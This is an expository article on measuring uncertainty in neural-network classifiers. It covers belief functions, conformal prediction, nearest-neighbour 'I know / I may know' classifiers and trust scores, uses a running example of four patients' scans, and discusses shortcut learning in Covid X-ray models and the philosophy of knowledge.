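|---|---|---|---|
| Peter did it | 0 | 1 | 0.467 |
| John did it | 0 | 1 | 0.467 |
| Mary did it | 0 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| A man did it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.933 |

The last column shows the pignistic probability, which turns a belief function into an ordinary probability distribution by dividing the mass of each set equally among its members.

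The three theories agree here because one of the two sets with mass lies inside the other. In another of Manchingal's examples, class 1 has a mass of 0.5, class 3 has 0.1, and the set of classes 1 and 2 has 0.4. The plausibilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. No class has a plausibility of 1, so no possibility measure can represent this evidence. Credal sets are the most general of the three, since some do not correspond to any belief function.

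If nothing is known about a patient, a belief function assigns all its mass to the set {diseased, healthy}, and the probability of disease can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the patient's risk is known to be one half, each diagnosis gets a mass of 0.5, and the probability of disease is exactly 0.5.

### Who sets the width

Somebody has to decide how wide the set should be, which is the obvious objection to this approach. One way to get an interval from counts is to start with every Beta distribution whose parameters add up to 2, update each by Bayes' rule, and take the lowest and highest means. With the earlier case numbers, patient A's interval runs from 0.976 to 0.980, D's from 0.5998 to 0.6002, and B's from 0 to 1. The width is 2 / (n + 2) after n cases, so it shrinks as Keynes's weight grows.

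But the total of 2 is a choice. If the parameters add up to 20 instead, the lower end of A's interval is 0.94. If they may add up to anything, the interval stays at 0 to 1 however much data there is, because some prior is always strong enough to outweigh the data. A learner therefore has to rule out some priors at the start to learn anything.

A defender can reply that this choice does less harm than the choice of a prior. Raising the 2 to 20 changes how fast A's interval narrows but does not change B's interval. With the two candidate networks from earlier, changing the prior moved B's score from 0.50 to 0.97.

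### Deciding with a set

A doctor still has to act, and an interval does not determine which action has the lowest expected loss. Suppose again that a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2.

The Γ-maximin rule compares options by their worst cases. The worst-case expected loss from naming the disease is 0.024 for A, 0.40 for D and 1 for B, so the system answers for A and refers the other two. The rule also fits the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. If the probability of red in Urn I lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.3 on either colour, compared with 0.5 in Urn II.

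Maximality is more cautious, discarding an action only if another is better under every distribution in the set. For D, a referral beats both diagnoses throughout the interval, so it is the only action left. For B, each diagnosis is best under some distribution in the set, so the rule discards nothing. This rule does treat B and D differently, but it doesn't help the doctor choose an action for B.

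Someone who judges bets by their worst case can also miss a certain gain. Suppose they are offered a bet that pays $15 if the ball from Urn I is red and loses $10 if it is black, and then a second bet on the same ball with the colours reversed. If their interval for the probability of red is 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has a worst expected value of −$2.50, so they reject both, although the two together would have paid $5 for certain. The usual reply is that they should judge the two bets together, which works if they know that the second one is coming.

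Pignistic probabilities avoid these problems by replacing the interval with a single number. B's interval becomes 0.50, the same number a patient with a known risk of one half gets.

### A network that outputs belief functions

Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, and a thousand classes form far too many to list. The random-set neural network, introduced in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) and developed in Manchingal's thesis, therefore outputs beliefs only for single classes and selected larger sets. To select the larger sets, the method takes features of the training images from an ordinary network, compresses them to three dimensions and fits an ellipsoid around each class. It keeps the sets whose ellipsoids overlap most, 20 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 3,000 for ImageNet's thousand.

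For a photograph of a cat, the target is 1 for every set that contains "cat" and 0 for the rest. The loss is binary cross-entropy, applied to each output separately. The program then recovers the masses by subtraction. If the beliefs are 0.3 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.9 for {cat, dog}, the pair has a mass of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. Small penalties discourage negative masses and totals above 1. If some masses are still negative, the program sets them to zero, and it gives any missing mass to the set of all classes. The classifier picks the class with the highest pignistic probability, and the gap between that class's highest and lowest probability measures ignorance.

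Manchingal compared this network with an ordinary network, an ensemble of five, an epistemic neural network and two Bayesian approximations, all with the same 50-layer architecture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three collections, then the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks and images from ImageNet-O for the ImageNet networks.

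| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | House numbers | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5 | 71.6 | 79.9 | 0.949 | 0.604 |
| Ensemble of five | 92.7 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 0.938 | 0.554 |
| Ordinary network | 92.1 | 65.5 | 78.6 | 0.931 | 0.543 |
| Epistemic neural network | 91.6 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.928 | 0.547 |
| Laplace-bridge Bayesian network | 90.0 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 0.881 | 0.411 |
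| Function-space Bayesian network | 80.3 | 53.3 | 62.6 | 0.806 | 0.506 |

The random-set network led throughout, often narrowly, and needed only one pass per image. Manchingal also reports that it had the lowest calibration error, although the ensemble's was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.0482 against 0.0484). Using the same training recipe for every method is fair in one sense, but it may have worsened some methods' results. The function-space method, for example, did worse than its developers had reported with a smaller network.

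The width of the credal set was less consistent. It averaged 0.007 on familiar CIFAR-10 images, 0.26 on house numbers and 0.59 on photographs of scenery. On ImageNet it averaged 0.238 for familiar images and 0.272 for ImageNet-O, a small difference given standard deviations of around 0.27.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the width measures ignorance. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the best output for {cat, dog} is the probability that the image shows a cat or a dog. If 60% of such images show cats and 40% show dogs, the best outputs are 0.6 for {cat}, 0.4 for {dog} and 1.0 for {cat, dog}, which leaves the pair a mass of zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore output ordinary probabilities, and its credal sets would have no width, even for a kind of image with only three examples. Width appears only when the outputs for the single classes do not add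 up to the output for the set. This may well happen more often on unfamiliar images, as the results for house numbers suggest, but neither this training nor evidential training rewards a width that accurately reflects ignorance.

### Possibilities and intervals in 2026

Possibility theory avoids the problem with p². If no rate is favoured in advance, the possibility of a rate is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any rate. After nine diseased patients and one healthy one, a rate of 0.9 has a possibility of 1 and a rate of 0.5 has a possibility of 0.025. Before any patients are observed, every rate has a possibility of 1, and so does every value of p².

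*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* extends this to networks. Each possible score for a scan is given the same possibility as the best-fitting network that would produce it. For the two candidate networks discussed earlier, both scores for B, 0.98 and 0.02, would be fully possible, and no odds would be assigned between the networks.

Nobody can search all networks for every score, so the method assumes that a large network can give any one training image any score without changing its scores for the others. The possibilities for that image then depend only on its own label. Training therefore takes little computation, but it ignores the information that determines weight, because the target is the same for a scan with 5,000 close neighbours as for a scan with none. The network's evidence could also grow without limit, so the training adds a penalty on evidence for the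 wrong classes. In a test on bird photographs, removing the penalty lowered the average score for detecting unfamiliar images from 72 to 54 out of 100. The width again depends partly on a setting that engineers tune.

In tests, the method's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the CIFAR-100 training set grew, while that of a standard evidential network sometimes rose. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the method scored 91.7 for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, against 89.7 for the random-set network. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the best evidential variant was ahead, at 75.4 against 73.3. The experiments also cast some doubt on Manchingal's comparison with ensembles, because with a different architecture an ensemble classified 75.5% of CIFAR-100 correctly and the random-set network only 68.6%.

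*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) bases its intervals on disagreement between predictors. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and derives its final answer from them. Five small predictors, or heads, each estimate the probability of every concept, and the interval for a concept runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. Applied to the five scores in the earlier table, this method would give 0.97 to 0.99 for patient A, 0.12 to 0.98 for B and 0.58 to 0.62 for D.

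Adding heads can widen such an interval but never narrow it, and like an ensemble's spread, it doesn't reveal errors that all the heads share. Mukherjee and colleagues use the variance between heads as their epistemic score instead of the interval's width. On restaurant reviews, the score's correlation with mistakes was 0.19 with three heads, 0.29 with five and 0.31 with fifteen. Giving all the heads the same dropout rate lowered the correlation with five heads to 0.20.

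A separate head estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. But the head was trained on the annotators' disagreement, and without that training its correlation fell to the same 0.356. The aleatoric and epistemic scores picked out different concepts. Correcting the five predictions with the highest aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

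### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this reverses the usual order, because the user fixes the level of uncertainty first and the prediction adjusts to it.

It starts with a nonconformity measure, which is any rule that scores how strange a labelled example looks among other examples. For a new scan, the program tries each label in turn:

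1. It adds the scan to the earlier cases, provisionally with that label.
2. It computes the nonconformity score of every case, including the new one.
3. It computes the label's p-value, the fraction of all these scores that are at least as high as the new one.
4. It puts the label in the prediction set if the p-value is above 0.05.

The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Suppose there are 99 earlier patients. With the correct label attached, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, as *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score is among the five highest, which has a 5% chance. The guarantee holds for any nonconformity measure, though a bad one produces large sets. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*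 adds an upper limit: if no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds the chosen level by at most 1 / (n + 1) for n earlier cases, so here it lies between 95% and 96%.

*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) applies the method to a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. The p-value was 80.56% for dyspepsia, 5.72% for an inflamed gallbladder and below 3% for each of the other seven. At the 90% confidence level, the prediction set contains only dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis. At 95% it also contains the gallbladder diagnosis, and at 99% it contains five diagnoses.

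### Confidence without credibility

The p-values contain more information than the set. Gammerman and Vovk summarize them with two numbers:

confidence = 1 − second-largest p-value

credibility = largest p-value

High confidence means that every other label fits badly, and low credibility means that the chosen label does too. In one example, a program classified a handwritten 6 as a 4, although the digit resembled nothing it had learned. The p-value was 1.43% for "4" and 1.07% for the runner-up, "2", so the confidence was 98.93% and the credibility 1.43%.

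For the clinic, suppose that the nonconformity measure is based on distance from earlier scans with the same label. The p-values might look like this:

| Patient | p-value for "diseased" | p-value for "healthy" | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 62% |
| B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| D | 0.55 | 0.41 | 59% | 55% |

These two numbers separate B from A and from D. Patient C would again look like A.

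However, the separation depends on the nonconformity measure. If the measure were 1 minus the network's score for the label, A, B and C would all get 0.02 for "diseased" and therefore identical p-values. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) classified an iris with unusually long sepals, using 24 other flowers and three different measures. All three gave the correct species with a confidence of 92% or 96%, but the credibility was 32% when the measure compared distances to the nearest flowers, 8% when it used the average of each species, and 100% when it used a dividing line between the species.

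Researchers often measure uncertainty only by the size of the prediction set. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that very different p-values can produce the same set, and applies measures of credal uncertainty to all the p-values together. With two labels at the 99% level, for instance, p-values of 0.62 and 0.004 produce a set containing only the first label, and so do p-values of 0.02 and 0.004.

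### What the 95% applies to

The coverage guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 patients have familiar scans and 10 have scans like B's. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 950 of the familiar patients and none of the other 10, coverage is still 95%. The clinic could run the procedure separately for unfamiliar scans, but it would need scans of that kind with confirmed diagnoses.

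Shafer and Vovk accept that the 95% describes how often the procedure is right, not how likely a single prediction is to be right. With two classes, a set that contains both labels is certain to be right and an empty set is certain to be wrong, so nobody who has seen either set should still bet at 95%. They reply that a probability for the individual case would require facts about the population that nobody has, and that knowing that 95% of one's predictions are correct is useful.

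Gammerman and Vovk also compared conformal prediction with Bayesian prediction on artificial data. They gave both methods a prior that implied weights about a hundred times smaller than the true ones. The Bayesian 90% intervals then contained only about 15% of the correct values. The conformal intervals became much wider and therefore less useful, but they were not misleading because they kept their coverage.

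*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) uses conformal prediction to set the width of a credal set from held-out data. The method needs examples whose outcome is a distribution, such as the shares of annotators who chose each label. If these shares lie within 0.1 of the network's scores for 95% of the held-out examples, the credal set for a new image contains roughly all distributions within 0.1 of the network's scores for that image. The coverage is again an average, so the set for an unfamiliar image could be far too narrow.

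These guarantees no longer hold if new patients come from a different population. Credibility can help to detect this. Among exchangeable patients, at most 1% should have a credibility of 1% or less, so if 20 of the next 100 patients do, something has probably changed. A single patient with low credibility is weaker evidence, because B's 0.6% may mean that the scan is of a new kind, or that B is one of the few ordinary patients whose scans look this odd.

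## Classifiers that look for support in their training data

If a classifier gives a new scan a score of 0.98 for "diseased", a program can search the training set for similar scans and check their diagnoses. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, built such a program and called it an epistemic classifier. They modelled it on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

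### Belief, support and justification

The epistemic classifier adds a search to an ordinary trained network. For each new scan, it takes five steps.

1. The network classifies the scan. Its answer, such as "diseased", is the belief.
2. The program records the numbers that the scan produces in a few chosen layers.
3. In each of these layers, it finds all the training scans within a fixed distance of the new one. The set of their labels is that layer's support.
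4. If any layer has no support, the justification is empty. Otherwise, the justification is the union of the supports, so it includes every label that at least one neighbour has in at least one layer.
5. The program compares the belief with the justification. The verdict is "I know" if the belief is the only label there, "I may know" if there are others as well, and "I don't know" if the belief is not there at all.

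"I don't know" usually means that the scan has no close neighbours in the training data. But the rule gives the same answer when the scan has many neighbours and all their labels differ from the network's prediction, which suggests a mistake more than a new kind of scan.

The verdicts depend heavily on the fixed distance. If it is tiny, no scan has neighbours and every verdict is "I don't know", while a huge distance gives every scan neighbours from all classes, so every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the distance that gives the most "I know" verdicts on held-out examples. On artificial data with two clouds of points, the highest share of "I know" verdicts they could reach fell from nearly 100% to about 44% as the clouds overlapped more. The share should fall, because nobody can tell which cloud a point in the overlap came from.

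They also recommend searching in two layers, one closer to the input and one closer to the output. By the last layer, a misclassified image may already look like a typical member of the wrong class. Near the input, distances take a lot of computation and often have little to do with what the image shows.

### Verdicts for the four patients

Suppose the distance is small enough to take in about ten of patient A's 500 similar cases.

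| Patient | Neighbours in both layers | Justification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 diseased | {diseased} | I know |
| B | none | empty | I don't know |
| C | 10 diseased | {diseased} | I know |
| D | 6 diseased, 4 healthy | {diseased, healthy} | I may know |

Unlike the scores, the verdicts separate B from A. They also separate B from D. C gets the same verdict as A because its neighbours have the same framing and the same diagnosis.

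A single healthy neighbour is enough to change A's verdict from "I know" to "I may know", and ten of the 500 similar patients were healthy. If 98% of such patients have the disease, the probability that all the neighbours are diseased is 0.82 for ten neighbours and 0.36 for fifty. With all 500 cases in range, A gets the same verdict as D. More evidence of the same kind therefore makes "I know" less likely, even though it increases Keynes's weight. Wrong labels also make "I know" less likely. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a scan with fifty neighbours that all truly have the disease still has a 39% chance of getting "I may know".

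A proportion would be less brittle than a union. *NObSP* (2026), which is mainly about breaking a network's output into parts, defines "neighborhood class purity" as the share of the nearest training examples that have the predicted label. Purity would be 0.98 for A and 0.60 for D. A high score with low purity is a sign of overconfidence. But the measure always uses the same number of neighbours, however far away they are, so it gives B a purity value too.

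### Noise and deliberate attacks

Virani and colleagues tested the method on six datasets: simulated electricity grid stability, iris flowers, Italian power demand, artificial time series, MNIST handwritten digits, and German traffic signs. They compared it with a baseline that outputs "I know" whenever the softmax score is above a threshold, and with a version of the method that uses a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead of a fixed distance. To make the comparison fair, they tuned both to give about as many "I know" verdicts on normal data as the fixed-distance version.

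They then disturbed the test data with either random noise or an adversarial attack, which computes small changes to an input that make the network misclassify it. The table shows the share of "I know" verdicts, with the network's accuracy on those cases in brackets.

| Test data | Softmax threshold | Fixed number of neighbours | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal | 62.2% (99.8%) | 67.1% (99.9%) | 59.0% (99.7%) |
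| Digits, uniform noise | 30.6% (88.8%) | 23.4% (97.6%) | 10.8% (90.1%) |
| Digits, attacked | 85.1% (2.6%) | 22.2% (2.8%) | 0% |
| Traffic signs, normal | 46.6% (100%) | 59.5% (100%) | 48.8% (99.9%) |
| Traffic signs, attacked | 63.1% (6.4%) | 41.4% (9.9%) | 14.0% (1.5%) |
| Time series, attacked | 24.3% (56.2%) | 44.0% (95.5%) | 34.3% (94.2%) |

The difference was largest on the attacked digits. The attack made the softmax baseline more confident than it had been on normal digits, while the fixed-distance version gave no "I know" verdicts at all. The fixed-distance version was less successful on traffic signs, where it gave "I know" verdicts for 14% of the attacked signs and was nearly always wrong about them. Results on the electricity data with very heavy noise were similar to those on the digits. The baseline gave "I know" verdicts in 93% of cases and was right in 43% of those, whereas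 the fixed-distance version gave them in 0.1% of cases.

This caution also affects normal data that the network classifies correctly. The digit network was right 96% of the time, but the fixed-distance version withheld "I know" from 41% of normal digits, and the network had classified nine in ten of those correctly. A doctor who reviewed every case without an "I know" would spend most of the time confirming correct answers. The softmax baseline withheld "I know" from normal digits at nearly the same rate, partly because Virani and colleagues had tuned it that way.

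These are early results on small networks. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of 32 units each. The attacks targeted only the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the neighbour search could try to fool the search as well.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours and the trust score

The epistemic classifier builds on two methods from 2018. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, also search for neighbours in a network's layers, but they always take the 75 nearest training examples in each layer. For every possible label, they count how many of these neighbours have a different label. They then compare this count with the counts that several hundred held-out examples get for their correct labels. This is conformal prediction with the number of disagreeing neighbours as the nonconformity measure, and the credibility of an answer is again its p-value.

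Suppose the network has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours in total, and six of patient A's neighbours are healthy. If 450 of 750 held-out cases have at least six neighbours labelled differently from the case itself, A's credibility is 0.60. Patient D has 120 healthy neighbours. If only 60 held-out cases have at least that many differently labelled neighbours, D's credibility is 0.08.

Credibility was usually low for unfamiliar images. A network trained on handwritten digits gave printed letters an average softmax score of 33%, but their average credibility was 6%. A network trained on photographs of house numbers gave pictures of animals and vehicles an average softmax score of 52%, but their average credibility was 15%. The method classified normal images about as accurately as the original networks.

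But low credibility can mean either that a scan is unfamiliar or that it is ambiguous, as D's is. Credibility can also be high for an unfamiliar scan. Patient B has 75 nearest neighbours in each layer even if all of them are far away. If they are all diseased, none has a conflicting label and B's credibility is 1. Virani and colleagues avoid this by counting only neighbours within a fixed distance.

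Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances instead of counts. They first remove outliers from each class, then compute

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 means another class is closer than the one the classifier chose. The four patients might have the following distances.

| Patient | Distance to diseased | Distance to healthy | Trust score |
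|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The ratio flags B and D in the same way because it discards the distances themselves. Far from all the training data, the distances to the two classes become nearly equal in proportion, so the trust score approaches 1.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it probably does not. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, since the best possible classifier would call scans like D's "diseased" and be wrong about 40% of them. In tests on datasets with few features, the trust score was better than the classifier's own score at identifying correct and incorrect answers. On larger image collections it helped little or not at all, and Jiang and colleagues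 call the result for CIFAR-100 essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) therefore uses a model that takes both the similarity to neighbours in every class and the classifier's own output.

### Recent work with neighbours

In *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) compare each new image with a separate set of labelled images that the network has not trained on. They retrieve the most similar images and use the network's predictions for these neighbours, not their labels. They run the network many times with dropout, take a low estimate of each class's probability as the mass for that class, and assign the remaining mass to ignorance. They then merge the neighbours into one belief function using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses of independent pieces of evidence and discards the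 contradictory combinations. The answer is labelled "certain" only if the network and the merged neighbours favour the same class and both beliefs exceed a threshold.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced fewer confident mistakes than a fixed limit on entropy, and a few neighbours were enough. But Dempster's rule can make ambiguous evidence look conclusive. Suppose each of D's neighbours has a mass of 0.58 for "diseased", 0.38 for "healthy" and 0.04 for ignorance. Merging five of them gives a belief of 0.88 in "diseased", and merging ten gives 0.98. The rule treats the neighbours as independent evidence of one fact about D, although they are different patients with the same risk. D's own belief of 0.58 would still be below a threshold of 0.8, so the system would not call the answer certain.

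Using predictions instead of labels also has a drawback. If the network misclassifies a certain pattern, it will probably misclassify the neighbours with that pattern too, and the wrong predictions will agree. The confirmed labels in the evidence set could reveal the error.

*GEM-FI* (2026), which presents a variant of evidential learning, checks how a classifier behaves as support from its training data falls. It measures support by the distance to the ten nearest CIFAR-10 training images in the network's feature space. As support fell, uncertainty rose, and the cross-entropy loss and Brier score got worse. The paper describes this as worse calibration, but both losses also rise when images are harder to classify. The result still fits the idea that the same confidence score is less reliable when the training data contains few similar examples.

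### Which examples an output depends on

Training data attribution looks for the training examples that led to a scan's score, which are not necessarily the ones most similar to the scan. It does this by estimating how the score would change if certain examples had been missing from the training set. Retraining the network without each example in turn would take far too long, so engineers use approximations. One of them, the influence function, estimates the effect of removing an example by using the trained network's gradients, which describe how small changes in the weights affect the loss.

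Well-supported answers are a problem for this approach, because no single example matters much to them. If 500 cases support A's diagnosis, removing any one of them from the training data would barely change the network's score. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) instead score whole groups of examples, according to how much the entropy of the prediction would rise without the group. To make this practical for large networks, they replace the network with an approximate Gaussian process.

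In the two-feature network from the discussion of the Laplace approximation, all 500 training examples activate only the first feature, so they reduce the variance of that feature's weight from 1 to 1/501. For a new input that activates the same feature, removing one example raises the entropy of the predicted value, excluding noise, by 0.0014 bits, and removing all 500 raises it by 4.5 bits. For an input that activates only the second feature, like B's scan, removing any or all of them doesn't change the entropy. The increase in entropy roughly measures how much evidence there is, and it would count D's thousands of cases as evidence even though their diagnoses differ.

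Attribution could also replace some of the retraining that ensembles require. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests using it to predict what a network would output after training on a different sample, and treating the spread of these predictions as epistemic uncertainty. In a trial with influence functions on a small digit network, the estimates fell short, probably because, according to the paper, influence functions start from a single trained network and miss the randomness of training.

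The usual way to check attributions is to retrain the network on many random subsets of the data and see how well the attributions predict the resulting outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this check with much less computation by correcting for the randomness of training and for the bias from using a limited number of subsets.

Passing such a check does not prove that an attribution reflects what a particular network has learned. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that TRAK, a popular method, gives informative scores even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A list of the scans that influenced C's score would contain scans with the same framing, but it would not show whether the framing or the lung tissue had mattered.

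### Near in the network, different in meaning

Virani and colleagues consider the choice of distance their most crucial difficulty. Two images can be close together in a layer but show different things, or far apart but show the same thing. Distance reflects content better in later layers, because training pulls images of the same class together. But training can also pull in images that do not belong to the class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this problem, called feature collapse, in DUQ, a method that learns a centre for each class and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre. DUQ needs an extra penalty during training to prevent feature collapse.

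In *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification*, the same research group (Bhushan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tried to learn a better space for comparing images. They trained a classifier together with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here 16 numbers) and then redraws the image from it. They searched for a fixed number of nearest neighbours among the codes, hoping that images with similar codes would also look similar to people.

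The classifier that checked only neighbours gave the verdict "I know" for 88.5% of traffic signs altered by a strong attack, and all of these classifications were wrong. The attack had evidently moved the signs' codes among those of other classes. So Bhushan and colleagues added a second test, which withholds "I know" if the redrawn image differs too much from the original. This reduced "I know" verdicts from 88.5% to 6.7% on attacked signs, but also from 89.7% to 57.3% on normal signs.

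### When the neighbours mislead

These classifiers rely on the neighbouring training examples being labelled correctly. Isolated labelling errors are often easy to spot. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where their method gave high credibility to a label other than the official one, and found a "4" labelled as a 9 and a "5" labelled as a 1. Systematic errors are harder to spot. If radiologists misread a certain pattern in the same way every time, all the neighbours have the same wrong label, and the classifier reports the wrong answer as well supported.

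The neighbours may also share a misleading feature with the input. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known network classified as "basketball". The nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the network's answer changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed tennis players on grass, often dressed in white as Obama was. A person can guess what went wrong by looking at these neighbours, but a program can't do so from their labels alone.

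*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several methods detect images that contain a shortcut but not the object that usually goes with it. On average over five collections, the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.619 for the softmax score. The distance scored 0.986 on bird photographs, where the unfamiliar images were landscapes without birds. It was close to guessing (0.545) on portraits, where the classes were hair colours, hair colour was correlated with gender, and the unfamiliar images showed bald men.

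They assume that training images a simple classifier gets wrong either lack their class's usual shortcut or have another class's, so their own method gives these images a separate centre within their class. This raised the average to 0.850, but the result for portraits to only 0.616. They also found that training the network further on the bird photographs generally made detection worse, especially for methods based on distances inside the network. This is bad news for the clinic, because its network learned its features from scans in which framing and disease go together.

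Even a perfect detector of this kind would not flag patient C, because it flags only scans that have the framing without the disease, and C's scan has both.

### Knowledge without truth

Virani and colleagues keep two of the three conditions for knowledge, justification and belief, but drop truth because a classifier cannot check whether its answer is true when it gives it. They also argue that most scientific knowledge is justified belief.

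Norton's *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) defends the same move on philosophical grounds. Claims about the world rest on inductive evidence, and even the strongest inductive evidence can support a falsehood, so we can never establish with certainty that such a claim is true. If knowledge requires truth, he argues, we can't affirm that anything in our best science is knowledge. He would drop the truth requirement and count any belief with strong enough inductive support as knowledge.

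He illustrates this with a version of the stopped clock. You see noon on a tower clock and then on a second clock in a shop window. The second clock is further evidence, but both may depend on a master clock that someone has set to noon for maintenance. However much evidence you collect, no narrator ever tells you the real time. The examples in the philosophical literature seem to go beyond the evidence only because their authors declare what is true.

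Most epistemologists keep truth as a condition of knowledge, because they find it overwhelmingly plausible that nobody can know something false. They can do so while accepting that certainty is impossible, since a definition may include a condition that we can only check fallibly. Strong evidence that it is noon is equally strong evidence that the belief "it is noon" is true, so someone with that evidence can reasonably claim to know the time, and withdraw the claim if the belief turns out to be false. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) keeps the truth condition for machines too, and measures truth by how closely a prediction matches the value observed later.

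The fixed-distance classifier returned "I know" for 14% of the attacked traffic signs, and nearly all of these answers were wrong. If justified belief is enough for knowledge even when the belief is false, and the neighbours count as justification, then the classifier knew that these signs belonged to classes they did not belong to. Virani and colleagues could reply that the justification was poor in these cases, but they could tell this only by comparing the classifier's answers with the correct labels, which is also how they measure accuracy. A hospital can make a similar comparison when a biopsy result arrives. The biopsy may also be wrong, but it does not depend on the network or its neighbours.

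Norton is willing to replace "knowledge" with "beliefs well-supported by experience." That phrase would describe an "I know" verdict more accurately, since the verdict means that the network's output agrees with nearby labels.

He also regards cases like the stopped clock as benign, because the belief was true and nobody was harmed, even though the evidence failed. That seems right for patient C alone, but a clinic uses the same classifier for the next patient, and the framing will support "diseased" just as strongly if that patient is healthy.

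## Correct answers reached for the wrong reason

Patient C gets the right diagnosis because of how the scan was framed. Something similar happened on a large scale in 2020, when several research groups reported neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) and found that most of the networks' performance came from differences in how and where the images were taken.

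### Two collections of X-rays

The reported networks had been trained on Covid X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design. They took their Covid cases from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific publications, and their negative cases from a set of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore correlated with the diagnosis.

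DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. These networks did no better on outside images, with an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the other collection.

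After two checks by DeGrave and colleagues, shortcuts remained the best explanation for the drop. The first check tested whether the Spanish cases were harder, since doctors tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in the X-ray. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

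### From accuracy to knowledge

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) uses the Covid networks to argue that an accurate classifier may still not deserve trust.

1. To trust a classifier is to treat its output as enough for belief, without looking into the matter further.
2. By the reliabilist standard, which asks only for a process that is usually right, beliefs based on an accurate classifier are justified.
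3. A justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge, and we should stop inquiring and act on a belief only if we know that it is true.
4. Knowledge requires safety. In similar situations where we would hold the same belief, the belief must also be true.
5. If a shortcut alone can trigger the output "diseased", there is a similar situation in which the shortcut is present, the patient is healthy and the output is still "diseased".
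6. The belief is therefore unsafe, so the user does not know that the output is correct and should not trust the classifier.

Vandenburgh supports the argument with examples from the theory of knowledge, and they fit classifiers to different degrees.

### Coins, buses and barns

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but what makes it true has nothing to do with his reasons. Similarly, patient C has the disease because of what is happening in the lungs, but gets a high score because of the framing.

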